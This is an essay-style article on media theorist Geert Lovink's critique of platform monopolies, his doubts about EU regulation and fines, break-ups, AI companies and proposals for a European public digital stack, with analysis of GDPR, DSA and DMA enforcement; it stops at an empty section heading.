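# Geert Lovink on platform regulation, European digital sovereignty and public alternatives

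## Lovink's background and his account of platform power

Geert Lovink (born 1959) is a Dutch media theorist and internet critic who founded the Institute of Network Cultures, a small research centre in Amsterdam, in 2004. For more than a decade his main subject has been platforms. These are centrally owned online services, such as Facebook, Google and Uber, that bring users, suppliers and advertisers together and set the terms of their dealings. He thinks that a handful of platform companies have taken over an internet that once looked decentralised, and he doubts that European rules and fines will end their control. His views, set out in books, essays and interviews, have shifted over the years.

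### From squatters' papers to the Institute of Network Cultures

Lovink came to the subject through alternative media. In a July 2023 email interview with Carlos Scolari, he traced his work to the Amsterdam squatters' movement, where he co-founded a neighbourhood paper in 1979 and later a weekly, *bluf!*. His 1983 master's thesis, written with fellow activist Eveline Lubbers, discussed the weekly alongside other ways of funding independent media, a problem that has concerned him ever since. For about twenty years he had no ties to academia. He worked on free radio stations and small presses, spent nine years unemployed, and in the mid-1990s joined internet projects such as the mailing list nettime and the Digital City, an Amsterdam community network. The Digital City's founders had hoped for a decentralised network that citizens would run themselves. Lovink told the University of Amsterdam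 in November 2022, "We lost that battle in spectacular fashion."

After the dotcom crash, Lovink earned a doctorate in Australia, then returned to start the institute inside the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, a vocational institution. He chose not to pursue academic standing and accepted that he would have no academic research grants or doctoral students as a result.

The institute's main intervention on platforms began in July 2011, when Riphagen (2011), in *New INC Research Network*, announced Unlike Us. Lovink had devised the project with Korinna Patelis of the Cyprus University of Technology to study "social media monopolies and their alternatives". It brought together artists, designers, scholars, activists and programmers, and Lovink and Rasch (2013) collected some of the results in *Unlike Us Reader*. Its premise was that criticism of the dominant services and work on replacements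 belong together. Lovink had left Facebook around that time over its privacy violations, just when the Arab Spring had made the company look like an ally of democratic movements.

His books have grown darker since then. In *Sad by Design* (2019), he tied sadness to the design of social media. Eurozine, presenting his essay of the same name, called this sadness the "default mental state of the online billions". In *Stuck on the Platform* (2022), the seventh volume of his internet criticism, he covered the years 2019 to 2021 and asked why people stay on platforms when they know what is wrong with them. He published the essay *Extinction Internet* later that year and *Platform Brutality*, the eighth volume, in September 2025.

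The institute has since lost its place at the university. Lovink (2024) told nettime's subscribers in *Institute of Network Cultures closing at HvA mid 2026* that the group would leave and become an NGO. The cause was his compulsory retirement at 67, on 1 September 2026. The Institute of Network Cultures invited its community to three days of talks and parties in June 2026 (*INC Exit Fest*). The Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences scheduled his last lecture for 3 September and asked well-wishers to join or fund an association that would continue the work (*Farewell lecture by Geert Lovink*). In *Beyond the Platform*, a July 2026 interview with Gökhan Çolak, Lovink said that small cultural subsidies dried up from 2011 and that he never broke into academic funding. The institute was proud to have survived, he said, "but that's not a strategy". His account suggests how hard it is to sustain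 the kind of independent institutions he wants to take over from platforms.

### How platforms absorbed networks

In Lovink's writing, a "network" is a loose group of people who use computers to stay in touch and do things together. Somebody has to set it up and look after it. Anyone can join without formal membership and leave just as easily. For his generation, networks were a way out of older, more rigid forms of social life such as the family, the village, the church, the party and the nation.

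His fullest account of what went wrong is *Requiem for the Network* (2020), an essay he wrote in August 2019. Early internet users assumed that a network had a natural size limit, beyond which it would fall apart, regroup, and link up again with others as a "network of networks". Around the turn of the century that stopped happening, because the fast-growing online population flocked to the same few websites. Network scientists called this pattern a "scale-free" network, in which a few nodes collect most of the links and keep collecting more. Lovink treats the term as the concept that connects networks to platforms.

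Companies then used people's existing networks to grow quickly, copying users' address books and mapping who knew whom. Lovink argues that the loose structure of real networks was a nuisance to them after that, so they replaced it with "graphs" built around personal profiles. In the Çolak interview, he traces a change in the user's role to the blog, which turned the participant in a mailing list or forum into a guest on somebody else's site who could only respond, and later that response was reduced to a "like".

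Lovink argues that platforms "incorporated" networks and then dissolved them. He also writes that a platform is worthless unless real exchanges take place on it; a service full of dead accounts and bots has nothing to sell. People evidently still interact on platforms, but on his account they have lost the ability to decide together how they do so. His wording has become stronger over time. In 2019 he described networks as a "secondary invisible layer". By 2023 he was writing that the platform had "killed" their logic, and in 2026 he called networks "literally dead for a decade", though he added a few sentences later that they still exist technically, as infrastructure.

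Several of the people Lovink consulted for the *Requiem* essay disagreed with him, and he printed their replies. Tiziana Terranova, an Italian theorist of network culture, thought networks might be at their peak, with only the hopeful period over. This disagreement is partly about what "network" means. A reply from Sandeep Mertia in Delhi is harder to reconcile with Lovink's argument. Mertia wrote that people in India were using WhatsApp groups to organise local lunch deliveries, in competition with apps such as Zomato and Uber Eats. These groups run entirely on a platform, but they look much like the self-organised networks that Lovink was declaring dead.

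Lovink's claim that it is hard to work outside the platforms is better supported. He told Scolari that Google treats anyone who runs an independent mailing list with Gmail addresses on it as a spammer. Many services that call themselves decentralised rent their computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A group that leaves a platform therefore does not return to the internet as it was before platforms.

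### The route to monopoly

Lovink's explanation of how a few firms got so large is mostly economic, and he gave its most compact version to Çolak in 2026. In his account, governments first put the physical base of the internet into commercial hands by privatising public telecom infrastructure in the 1980s and 1990s. Venture capital, which is money invested in young firms in exchange for shares in the hope that a few will grow enormously, arrived in force around 1996 and 1997. The dotcom crash left behind a lot of "dark fibre", cable that had been laid but was not in use, and the next generation of web companies built on it. They could expand only once enough fibre, Wi-Fi and mobile masts were working. Smartphones then gave the general public constant access to their products.

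Without venture capital, a website grows in what Lovink calls an evolutionary way and stays small however good it is. With venture capital, it can pursue growth at any cost, running losses for years while it signs up users. Once it reaches critical mass, it no longer has to deal with competitors, because it can "invite", as Lovink puts it, other businesses in as suppliers and advertisers. Nobody forces a shop or a newspaper to join, but refusing becomes expensive once the customers are all in one place. In *Stuck on the Platform* (2022), Lovink went further, arguing that platforms do more than monopolise markets because "they own and shape them".

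Lovink regards all of this as deliberate. He told Scolari in 2023 that the venture capital model is solely focused on setting up monopolies and openly aims to eliminate competition.

Lovink's economic history is a sketch. He offers no figures, and he explains why firms without venture capital stay small better than he explains why most firms that receive it never become dominant. His term "critical mass" covers much the same idea as what economists would call network effects, the tendency of a service to become more useful to each person as others join. The order of events matters more for his politics than these gaps do. If investors were paying for monopoly from the beginning, a regulator who arrives once the platform is complete addresses the result but not the cause.

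### Why users stay

Monopoly alone does not explain why people remain on services they complain about. When Çolak asked whether dependency is a technological, economic or cultural problem, Lovink put the "psycho-cultural" side first and the financial side second. *Stuck on the Platform* opens with the first of Alcoholics Anonymous's twelve steps, the admission of powerlessness. In it, he writes that addiction and social conformism together keep users from going elsewhere, because the habit is physical and everyone they know is on the same service. He links this to "techno-feudalism", the argument by the economist Yanis Varoufakis and others that users are now to platform owners roughly what serfs were to a lord. He also borrows the security expert Bruce Schneier's comparison of users to people who move into a warlord's fortress and give up their autonomy for protection from bandits.

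Lovink told the University of Amsterdam in 2022 that the harm from dependency was "first of all psychological", and listed anxiety disorders, distorted self-image, weaker short-term memory and fragmented attention. These were assertions, and researchers still argue about how large such effects are and what causes them. *Stuck on the Platform* cites Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, who accuses critics of overstating, on almost no evidence, what social media firms can do to people's minds. Lovink replies that endless scrolling and compulsive liking are plain social facts, whatever one believes about manipulation.

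In 2026 Lovink also rejected what he called the medicalisation of the debate, naming the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who campaigns against smartphones in childhood: "Refuse to be labeled a patient." This is hard to reconcile with the language of addiction unless dependency is a condition that people share and have to escape together. He said roughly this to de Angelis (2026) in an email interview conducted in November 2025. He argued that blocker apps, offline weekends and awareness campaigns had made no noticeable difference, and said he had known since Unlike Us that "the individual guilt trip is going nowhere".

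### From distraction to injury

By 2023 Lovink had decided that his own writing had been "too soft", and he wrote *Platform Brutality* to correct this. *Out Now*, the Institute of Network Cultures' announcement of the book, gives the central thesis as the claim that social media "no longer just distracts—it wounds". The book's title draws on the Cameroonian political theorist Achille Mbembe, who has written about the extractive and destructive character of global capitalism.

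The harm Lovink describes is mostly hard to see. A person fails to get a home loan, a visa, a job or a discount and cannot find out why, or never learns that the offer existed. This may be discrimination or only a nuisance, and it may get worse later. He places such cases at the lower end of a "sliding scale" of violence, which starts with profiling people and sorting them by nationality, race, face or fingerprint, continues with the isolation of groups, and ends in expulsion or even extermination. Platforms matter here because their users have voluntarily built the most detailed records of opinions and friendships ever, and authoritarian governments can access them.

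Some of Lovink's views date back to his upbringing. His mother smuggled resistance newspapers by bicycle through Nazi-occupied Breda, and he learned at home to fight registration, identity cards and central databases. In 2022 he described refused mortgages and travel bans in western Europe as a real possibility for the future, but in 2025 he said that a violent turn had already taken place.

His example for de Angelis came from the United States. He quoted a report by the technology news site 404 Media that Google was hosting an app which uses facial recognition to identify immigrants and tells local police whether to contact ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Google was also removing apps that warned communities of ICE officers nearby. The case clearly shows a platform owner's control over an app store working in favour of state force. It is weaker evidence for the rest of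 the scale because it doesn't involve a social media profile or the hidden refusal of a loan or a job, for which Lovink relies on description.

### The three EU laws

Lovink usually speaks of "regulation" and "fines" without naming a statute. For platforms, these terms can refer mainly to three EU laws.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since May 2018. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, to process such data. It must collect no more than a stated purpose requires, keep the data secure and delete them once they are no longer needed for that purpose. People can demand to see, correct, move or erase the data an organisation holds on them. The rules also bind firms outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. National data protection authorities enforce the regulation,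 and in cross-border cases the authority of the country where the company has its main EU base leads. Article 83 sets the maximum fine at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, governs how online services handle content. Hosting services must let users report illegal material and must give reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account. Online platforms must also run a complaints system and label advertising. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", for example to elections or the protection of minors, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. The European Commission supervises the largest services on these systemic duties, and national regulators called Digital Services Coordinators oversee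 the smaller ones. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies only to "gatekeepers", very large companies that the Commission designates because other businesses depend on them to reach customers. They include Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Gatekeepers have had to comply since March 2024. They may not rank their own products above those of rivals, or combine personal data from different services without consent. They must let users remove pre-installed apps and take their data elsewhere, and must open their messaging services to competitors that ask. The Commission alone enforces the DMA, and can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to 20% for a repeated infringement. If a gatekeeper breaks the rules systematically, the Commission can temporarily bar it from buying other firms or, as a last resort, order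 it to sell parts of its business.

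## Why Lovink thinks EU regulation and fines are not enough

All three laws leave the platforms with their present owners unless the Commission orders a sale, which the DMA allows as a last resort. Lovink wants the companies broken up or gone, and he has doubted since at least 2022 that rules and fines will achieve either. He rejects regulation more firmly in some statements than in others.

### The position from 2022 to 2026

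In *In der Plattformfalle* (2022), the open-access German edition of *Stuck on the Platform*, Lovink rules out regulation, which he calls platform "governance", as a workable short-term strategy. He calls it naive to ask companies to please not collect data, and writes that no revolution will come from regulation and fines alone. He would rather prevent harmful technologies from taking hold than regulate them afterwards. The qualifiers "short-term" and "alone" still leave regulation some role.

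That passage doesn't mention the GDPR, the DSA or the DMA. The DSA and DMA were still going through the EU legislature when Lovink finished the book in December 2021. He comes closest to discussing the GDPR a few pages later, where he suggests that new services could be based on avoiding data rather than protecting it. This contrast is a little unfair to the GDPR, which also limits data collection. But under the GDPR, a company may still have a business purpose for personal data, and Lovink wants to question that purpose.

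In July 2023 Scolari quoted Lovink's sentence about fines back to him and asked what should be done instead. Lovink listed measures he called easy: breaking up monopolies, banning lobbying in Brussels, and removing companies like Google from the bodies that govern the internet. He did not elaborate on why regulation falls short.

A year later, Lovink repeated the complaint in *On Twitter, Musk and the Need for European Social Media Sovereignty*, an interview for the German magazine Telepolis (Wangerin, 2024), asking why Brussels can "only come up with fines and never just ban or breakup monopolies". However, two days before the interview's date, the Commission had effectively banned one feature of one app by making binding TikTok's promise to withdraw from the EU a scheme that paid users for watching videos.

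The harshest wording is in the Institute of Network Cultures' publicity copy for *Platform Brutality*, posted on Lovink's blog in September 2025. According to the announcement, the answer will not be regulation but "the dismantling of the platform principle itself". Lovink had already argued in 2022 that "platform socialism", the proposal to put platforms under democratic ownership, should abolish the platform, not embrace it.

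In July 2026 Lovink told Çolak that policy was "primarily focused on policing teenagers" and not on regulating platforms, let alone building alternatives to them. This complaint makes sense only if regulating platforms is worthwhile. The most consistent reading is that Lovink thinks regulation is insufficient and badly aimed, and sometimes overstates this as a rejection of all regulation.

### What the argument rests on

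Lovink never sets the argument out in steps, but most of the steps are in the 2022 book. He begins with the business model. Platforms treat their users as a resource to mine, so asking platforms to hold back means asking them to give up income. This is almost literally true of Meta, which earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, and much less true of Apple or Microsoft. It is also a better argument against appeals for voluntary restraint than against law. From November 2023, Meta gave Europeans a choice between paying a monthly fee and accepting tracking for advertisements. The Commission ruled in April 2025 that this broke the DMA. After two years of resistance, Meta partly gave way in December 2025 and agreed to offer a version of its services that uses less personal data.

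Lovink doesn't spell out the next step, so this is a reconstruction. A fine takes money from a company but leaves the same people in control and the same investors expecting growth, so it does not change the venture capital model that he blames for monopoly. This would explain why he insists in 2022 that campaigns for break-ups be kept separate from demands for regulation, even though he concedes that break-ups have a legal side.

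He also doubts that regulators are independent. He writes that the people who regulate Google themselves use Gmail, Google Docs and Google's data centres. He cites the economist Mariana Mazzucato and colleagues, who warned that a state that lets big technology firms run its digital transformation may lose its capacity to regulate them. In a later example, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which polices the EU's own institutions, found in March 2024 that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke the data protection rules for those institutions. The Commission was supervising Microsoft under the DMA while failing to control what Microsoft did with the Commission's data. But the supervisor ordered changes, and in July 2025 it accepted that the Commission had made them. Dependence on a supplier is embarrassing for a regulator and probably gives the supplier leverage, but in this case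 it did not prevent enforcement.

Lovink's evidence that lawyers and NGOs have failed to restrain the platforms is weaker. His "exhibit A" is Stop Hate for Profit, a 2020 advertiser boycott of Facebook that he calls largely symbolic. The failure of a boycott is little evidence of what a law can do.

Lovink's claim about lobbying has become more sweeping over time. In 2022 he wrote that Silicon Valley's lobbying in Brussels and Washington ultimately aims to prevent break-ups. In 2024 he told Wangerin that Brussels was "in the firm hands" of consultancies, large IT companies such as Microsoft and traditional telecom giants, whose power had to be broken first.

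Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, estimated in 2025 that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying the EU institutions. Coda Story describes the same sum as money that Silicon Valley spent on far-right members of the European Parliament, which is much narrower than what the two groups counted. In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening parts of the GDPR, including in ways that would make it easier to train AI on personal data.

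However, spending on lobbying does not establish control. The EU passed the DSA and the DMA despite strong opposition from the companies they bind. Some of the culprits Lovink lists are also rivals. European telecom operators have spent years asking Brussels to make American technology firms pay towards their networks. The record supports the claim that lobbyists weaken and delay laws, but "firm hands" is too strong.

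His explanation also leaves out pressure from the US government. Radsch and Schaake (2025) point out in *On European digital sovereignty and platform regulation with Marietje Schaake* that the two laws have faced a backlash from the Trump administration. After the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X, the United States barred the former commissioner Thierry Breton and four NGO members from entry, according to Observatoire des multinationales' *Inside the far-right network targeting Europe's digital rules*. If the Commission hesitates to act, fear of the US government may be at least as important a reason as the influence of consultants. The retaliation also suggests that American officials do not regard European rules as harmless.

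### What the fines have amounted to

The table lists prominent penalties under the three laws between 2021 and 2025.

| Law | Company | Date | Fine | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | Amazon | July 2021 | €746 million | Targeted advertising without a valid legal ground (Amazon went to court over it) |
| GDPR | Meta | May 2023 | €1.2 billion | Transfers of Europeans' data to the United States |
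| GDPR | TikTok | May 2025 | €530 million | Transfers of Europeans' data to China, and poor information about them |
| DMA | Apple | April 2025 | €500 million | Stopping app developers from pointing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere |
| DMA | Meta | April 2025 | €200 million | The choice between paying and accepting tracking |
| DSA | X | December 2025 | €120 million | Misleading blue check marks, a deficient advertising archive, and obstacles to researchers |

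The Irish data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion, about $1.3 billion at the exchange rate of the time. That was 1.1% of Meta's $116.6 billion revenue in 2022, the last full year before the decision, or about four days of revenue. The GDPR's ceiling of 4% would have allowed a fine of about $4.7 billion. Apple's DMA fine of about $570 million was much smaller in proportion, at 0.15% of its $391 billion annual revenue, against a ceiling of 10%.

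These numbers support Lovink's argument, but a fine's share of revenue is not quite the right test of whether it deters. A fine deters if it exceeds what the company gained by breaking the rule, allowing for the chance of not being caught. No regulator published a figure for what Meta gained from its data transfers. The fine also came with an order to stop the transfers, which could have forced Meta to reorganise its European services. The order lost most of its force in July 2023, when the Commission approved a new legal basis for sending data to the United States.

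Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook, drew a different conclusion from similar figures. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, he told a Canadian parliamentary committee that fines of billions of euros had no impact. He wanted fines of tens of billions every month. Lovink's objection would apply even to fines that large, since a company that pays 10% of its revenue still has the same owners. But large and frequent enough fines would make some business models unprofitable, and Lovink has no answer to this possibility.

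### Where EU law goes beyond fines

Supporters of the newer laws agree that the GDPR disappointed. *Putting the DSA into Practice*, a collection of essays on the law, compares ambitious rules without effective enforcement to a "paper tiger". The EU responded to the GDPR's failures by putting the Commission directly in charge of supervising the most powerful platforms under the DSA and by setting strict deadlines. The German political monthly Blätter welcomed the DMA as a commitment to active market design that would do away with competition rules too outdated to deal with platform power.

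The DMA's interoperability duties bear most directly on Lovink's account of why people stay on platforms. If a WhatsApp user can exchange messages with somebody on another app, leaving WhatsApp no longer means losing touch with everyone on it. Framer Framed (2022), an Amsterdam arts organisation, interviewed a researcher who had studied interoperability since 2008 as a way to give people a genuine choice, and who had pressed EU lawmakers for a broad duty. The European Parliament wanted to include social networks, but the final obligation covers only messaging. In November 2025 Meta began connecting WhatsApp in Europe to two small services, BirdyChat and Haiket. The result is modest, but it is a change to how a platform works rather than a fine. Lovink does not take up interoperability in his interviews with Scolari, Wangerin, de Angelis or Çolak.

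Lovink's concerns differ from those the DSA originally addressed. When de Angelis raised the deletion of posts about Gaza, Lovink replied that the underlying problem was that content is linked to people's identities, and that dissident content needs encrypted, anonymous delivery, which better complaints procedures would not provide. But the Commission has since moved closer to his concerns. He had told Wangerin that young people spend hours on TikTok because one app is endlessly fine-tuned, "a flow that simply doesn't stop". On 6 February 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok under the DSA, and Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) describes the law's potential to change platform design as crucial to the debate over "addictive" features. Preliminary findings are not a ruling, and another contribution to Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that regulators need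 a way to measure "digital well-being" before they can enforce it. Still, the findings are an attempt to regulate a platform's design, and Lovink complained about policing teenagers five months after they were issued.

He still had good reason for it. On 13 July 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, pledged an EU-wide social media ban for children (Rankin, 2026, *Ursula von der Leyen pledges EU-wide social media ban for children*). Digital rights campaigners at EDRi criticised the Commission's expert panel in *Turning up the heat* (2026) for backing indiscriminate age verification. Any such check requires users to prove something about who they are, which is hard to reconcile with Lovink's lifelong opposition to registration, though he did not make this connection to Çolak.

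Several others who share Lovink's complaint are more favourable to regulation. *An EU-Wide Social Media Ban Misses The Mark* (Böswald, 2025) argues that Europe should stop using children as a shortcut to regulating platforms and should require safe algorithms for everyone. *Social media age bans will fail because they are not radical enough* (Couldry, 2026) calls for a ban on business models that exploit attention, which would be a form of regulation that addresses the cause Lovink identifies. The Berlin think tank SWP (2026) accepts that digital regulation alone is not enough, and blames unclear law, insufficient requirements for algorithmic transparency, and regulators with far fewer resources than the companies. It recommends an independent European digital regulator. Lovink's view that rules are insufficient is therefore fairly mainstream by now, and the disagreement is over whether to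 strengthen them or put the effort elsewhere.

### Break-ups "within months"

Lovink told Scolari in 2023 that "Monopolies can be broken up within months." The American cases suggest otherwise:

- **Google's search business.** The US government sued in October 2020. A judge found in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly, but in September 2025 refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. He restricted its exclusive contracts and ordered it to share some search data with competitors.
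- **Google's advertising technology.** The government sued in January 2023 and won on the main question in April 2025. The two sides made their closing arguments on whether Google should have to sell its advertising exchange that November, almost three years after the case began.
- **Meta.** The Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2020 to undo the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. It lost in November 2025, because the judge was not persuaded that Meta still held a monopoly.

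Two of these cases each took nearly five years to reach a decision, and neither decision ordered a break-up. Even if Lovink meant only the separation and not the litigation, that can take years too. After more than seven years in court, the telephone company AT&T agreed to its break-up in January 1982 and completed it in January 1984. A legislature could avoid litigation by ordering a split directly, but the companies would still have to divide staff, contracts and software. "Within months" is best read as a claim that only political will is missing, but the Meta case counts against this too, because the government was willing and lost on the evidence.

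Europe's own route to a forced sale is slow. The DMA treats a gatekeeper as a systematic offender only after three non-compliance decisions in eight years, and the Commission must then investigate further before it can order a sale. At the end of 2025, Apple and Meta had one decision each. The Commission can also order a sale under ordinary competition law. In June 2023, a month before the Scolari interview, it took the preliminary view that only a sale of part of Google's advertising business would end the company's conflicts of interest. It fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 and asked for a plan, and Google proposed one without a sale. "Never" was therefore wrong about the Commission's intentions, although no sale had followed by the end of 2025.

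Splitting up Meta could restore some competition, but it would not dismantle "the platform principle". Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp would become separate companies, each still centrally owned and probably still dependent on advertising. Lovink's remark to Çolak that finance and technology "need to be decoupled" comes closer to addressing the cause he describes, but he does not explain who would decouple them or how.

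Lovink's call for an immediate ban on lobbying in Brussels has partial precedents. He noted that people had long demanded the same for the pharmaceutical, arms, agricultural and financial industries. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect health policy from the tobacco industry, and in February 2024 the European Parliament withdrew the access badges of Amazon's lobbyists after the company had declined to attend hearings on working conditions. A general ban would also have to cover trade associations, consultancies and sponsored think tanks, or companies would lobby through them. But if lobbyists really controlled the EU institutions, those institutions would not ban them. Lovink would presumably rely on the popular movement that comes first in his 2022 programme, ahead of any break-up.

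The governance bodies named in the 2022 book are the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, and ICANN, which coordinates domain names. Lovink argues that supposedly neutral engineers from Google and Facebook hold real political power there and block structural change. The history of QUIC, a protocol for faster web connections, partly supports this. Google designed it, ran it between its own browser and servers for years, and brought it to the IETF, which published it as a standard in 2021. But expulsion might achieve little, since Google was able to deploy QUIC before the IETF had agreed to anything. The IETF also has no corporate members to expel. People take part as individuals, so the ban would have to exclude engineers because of their employer.

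### AI firms and the "data strike"

Scolari also asked in 2023 whether the limits of regulation apply to AI companies. Lovink instead called AI "the perfect distraction", meant to keep attention away from platforms and who owns them. Elsewhere in the interview he spoke of AI's "failed marketing" and asked why anyone should waste time on the "AI question". He did not mention the EU's AI Act, which was then under negotiation, so his view of that law remains unknown.

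Lovink proposed a "planetary data strike". AI companies train their systems on texts and images without their makers' consent, so he wanted people to withhold them: "No data for you, my dear AI, sort it out yourself." He did not explain how the strike would work. It could not recover what companies have already copied, and it would need the kind of mass coordination he considers almost impossible for leaving Facebook. The GDPR gives individuals a limited way to withhold their data. When Meta began training AI on Europeans' public posts in May 2025, it had to let them object. That right depends on the kind of law he had dismissed, and the GDPR also put his own question, whether users had given consent, at the centre of European debate.

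More than a billion people now use AI, so the talk of failed marketing now looks mistaken. By July 2026 Lovink had changed his emphasis. He told Çolak that Google's search engine had begun to decline when ChatGPT arrived and that AI was eliminating middle-management jobs, although he still thought the industry was in a bubble. He now said the issue was "not software superiority but chips and scale". He added that there were already few players, that costs were astronomical, and that the industry stood for centralisation and political control in both the United States and China.

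This position is stronger than the one he took in 2023 because it treats AI as part of the ownership question, not as a diversion from it. The two are also connected in practice, since the judge who declined to make Google sell Chrome cited new competition from AI chatbots as one reason for restraint. But Lovink's position weakens the case for a data strike. If power over AI comes mainly from owning chips and data centres, users who withhold their posts and pictures don't reduce that power much.

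## European digital sovereignty and the public stack

Chips and data centres are two layers of what engineers call a "stack", the set of technologies that must work together to show anything on a screen. When someone opens a post on a phone, an app sends a request that follows a protocol, a shared set of rules for exchanging data. The request travels by mobile mast and fibre-optic cable to a data centre, where a server finds the post and sends it back. Each layer relies on the ones beneath it, so the owner of a lower layer has some power over everything that runs on top.

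In *EuroStack*, Bria, Timmers and Gernone (2025) divide the digital stack into seven layers: raw materials and energy, chips, networks, connected devices, cloud computing, software, and data and AI. Lovink's lists are shorter and vary, but they usually run from cables and data centres up to apps. He wants a "public stack", whose layers would serve public purposes instead of the profits of a few firms. He includes the infrastructure beneath apps because a replacement for Facebook gains little independence if it runs on Amazon's servers.

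### Bratton's *The Stack* and Lovink's stacktivism

The American theorist Benjamin Bratton gave the engineers' term a much wider meaning in *The Stack* (2016). He described the world's computing as one planet-sized machine with six layers: Earth, Cloud, City, Address, Interface and User. The Earth layer supplies minerals and energy, and the Address layer lets machines identify and find one another. In his 2020 essay *Principles of Stacktivism*, Lovink treated the book as a "theory toolbox". He liked that it put engineering, cities and geopolitics into one model, because specialists usually study these subjects separately. He also complained that European thinkers had produced nothing as ambitious.

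Lovink's main objection to Bratton's model was that it has no "society layer". It includes people as users, but Lovink found no place in it for the user as a "civilian actor". He thought it also left out the companies, governments and movements that build the layers or fight over them, along with their interests and ideologies. Lovink considered it important to ask who owns the internet's cables and data centres, a question Bratton's scheme does little to answer. He also applied this question to Bratton, who was then running a programme at the Strelka Institute in Moscow. Lovink argued that the institute had hired Bratton to keep politics out, but his only evidence was that oligarchs helped to finance it.

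With "stacktivism", Lovink tried to bring actors back into the discussion of the stack. He defined it as internet activism that ignores the noise on social media and works on the layers underneath. Stacktivists would connect people who rarely work together, such as volunteers who set up free Wi-Fi, interface designers, computer scientists and experts in internet governance. They would spend less time on upload filters and fake news and more on building "a next Internet".

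Lovink coined neither of his two main terms. He traced "stacktivism" to a 2013 meeting in London, whose organisers wanted a critical conversation about infrastructure. He had already used the word in *Sad by Design*. He traced "public stack" to a June 2018 workshop held by Waag, an Amsterdam organisation working on technology and society. People in art and hacktivism had proposed the phrase as a redesign of Bratton's scheme.

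In the essay, Lovink called stacktivism abstract "by definition" and described no stacktivist campaigns. He also printed a warning from Francesca Musiani, one of the researchers he consulted, that people too readily assume a decentralised protocol will produce decentralised politics or economics. This is a problem for the slogan "protocols, not platforms", which he adopted in the same essay. Email runs on open protocols, but by his own account Google can still make life impossible for people who run an independent mailing list.

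### Sovereignty, autarchy and diversity

The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant (August 2022) summarised the programme in Lovink's latest book as an "exodus movement" that would involve every layer, from undersea cables to apps. A year later, Lovink admitted to Scolari that the public stack "so far lacks pilots". He also distinguished three ideas that people often conflate when discussing European technology.

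The first, "techno-sovereignty", would give Europe control over the technology it depends on. Lovink thought the label sounded attractive but pointed out that Europe would still depend on other parts of the world. He rejected "techno-autarchy", which would mean producing everything at home. The supply figures support his position, since Europe would struggle to build a server if it cut itself off. According to Bria and colleagues, China controls about 90% of the world's rare earth refining, and Europe uses about 20% of the world's microchips but makes only 9%.

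Lovink's stated aim was "techno-diversity", an idea he took from the Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui, who argues that technology has no single universal path and that different cultures can develop it differently. Lovink did not spell out how this differs from sovereignty in practice, but one giant European platform under European law would count as sovereign without making technology any more diverse.

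Lovink was also sceptical that national governments could solve any of this, especially in Europe, and wanted vital infrastructure in local or regional hands. He gave Scolari no reasons. One possible reason is that national agendas compete, which Bria and colleagues partly blame for the troubles of Gaia-X, a Franco-German project for a European cloud. Another is that a national stack could end up under the control of politicians like Wilders, Le Pen, Meloni or Orbán. In 2024, when Wangerin asked about Elon Musk and the riots in Britain, Lovink replied that continental Europeans should first deal with these four and the AfD. He also distrusts Brussels, so it is unclear which public authority would run the parts of a public stack that are too big for a city or region.

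Lovink combined this with a warning against anti-American feeling: "Resentment is a bad doctor." He still considered anti-imperialist strategies valid, particularly in Latin America. His other statements fit the warning. In 2022 he told de Volkskrant that the danger now came mainly from China, because so many drones and security cameras in use were Chinese-made. The list of inspiring alternatives he gave de Angelis in 2025 included two American services, the messaging app Signal and the search engine DuckDuckGo. He objects far more to how a service makes its money and treats its users than to where it comes from.

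### A European social network, layer by layer

Suppose a group in the Netherlands starts a social network with European owners and staff. The table shows where American firms could still be involved.

| Layer | European or open option | Where a US firm could come in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cable | Fibre owned by European telecom operators | Traffic to America may use Google's Dunant cable, which lands in France, or MAREA, which lands in Spain and belongs partly to Microsoft and Meta |
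| Data centre | A European host such as OVH or STACKIT | Amazon, Microsoft or Google may own the servers, even in Frankfurt or Amsterdam; Intel or AMD probably designed the processors |
| Protocol | ActivityPub, an open standard for linking social networks | Nobody owns it, but Meta's Threads uses it too and could gain influence over how it develops |
| Application | Mastodon, open-source software that began in Germany | Most people would install the app from Apple's or Google's store and receive notifications through those companies' systems |
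| Funding | Donations, grants or public money | American investors could buy shares and push for rapid growth or a sale |

Some of these dependencies are more serious than others. Messages between two European users need not cross the Atlantic, and encryption limits what a cable owner can read. Data centres matter more, because the CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when the servers are in Europe. Michiel Leenaars, director of strategy at the Dutch NLnet Foundation, told Ströbele Romero in *Any dependency is a bad thing* that a company such as Microsoft or Amazon could also be forced to switch off a service that runs in its European data centres. He concluded that jurisdiction matters more than location.

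The network could avoid this by choosing a European host. It could also move later if its software did not rely on tools that only Amazon offers. The app stores would be much harder to avoid, because two American companies control nearly all access to smartphones in Europe, and a network that existed only as a website would be less convenient for most users.

The funding layer affects all the others, because whoever controls the company can change its host, protocol or business model. Bria writes in *Reclaiming Europe's Digital Sovereignty* that successful European start-ups turn to American venture capital and often move to Silicon Valley. The French AI company Mistral found a large European investor in the chip-equipment maker ASML, but Bria concedes that its models still rely on Nvidia chips and American cloud services.

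### EuroStack and the Commission's plans

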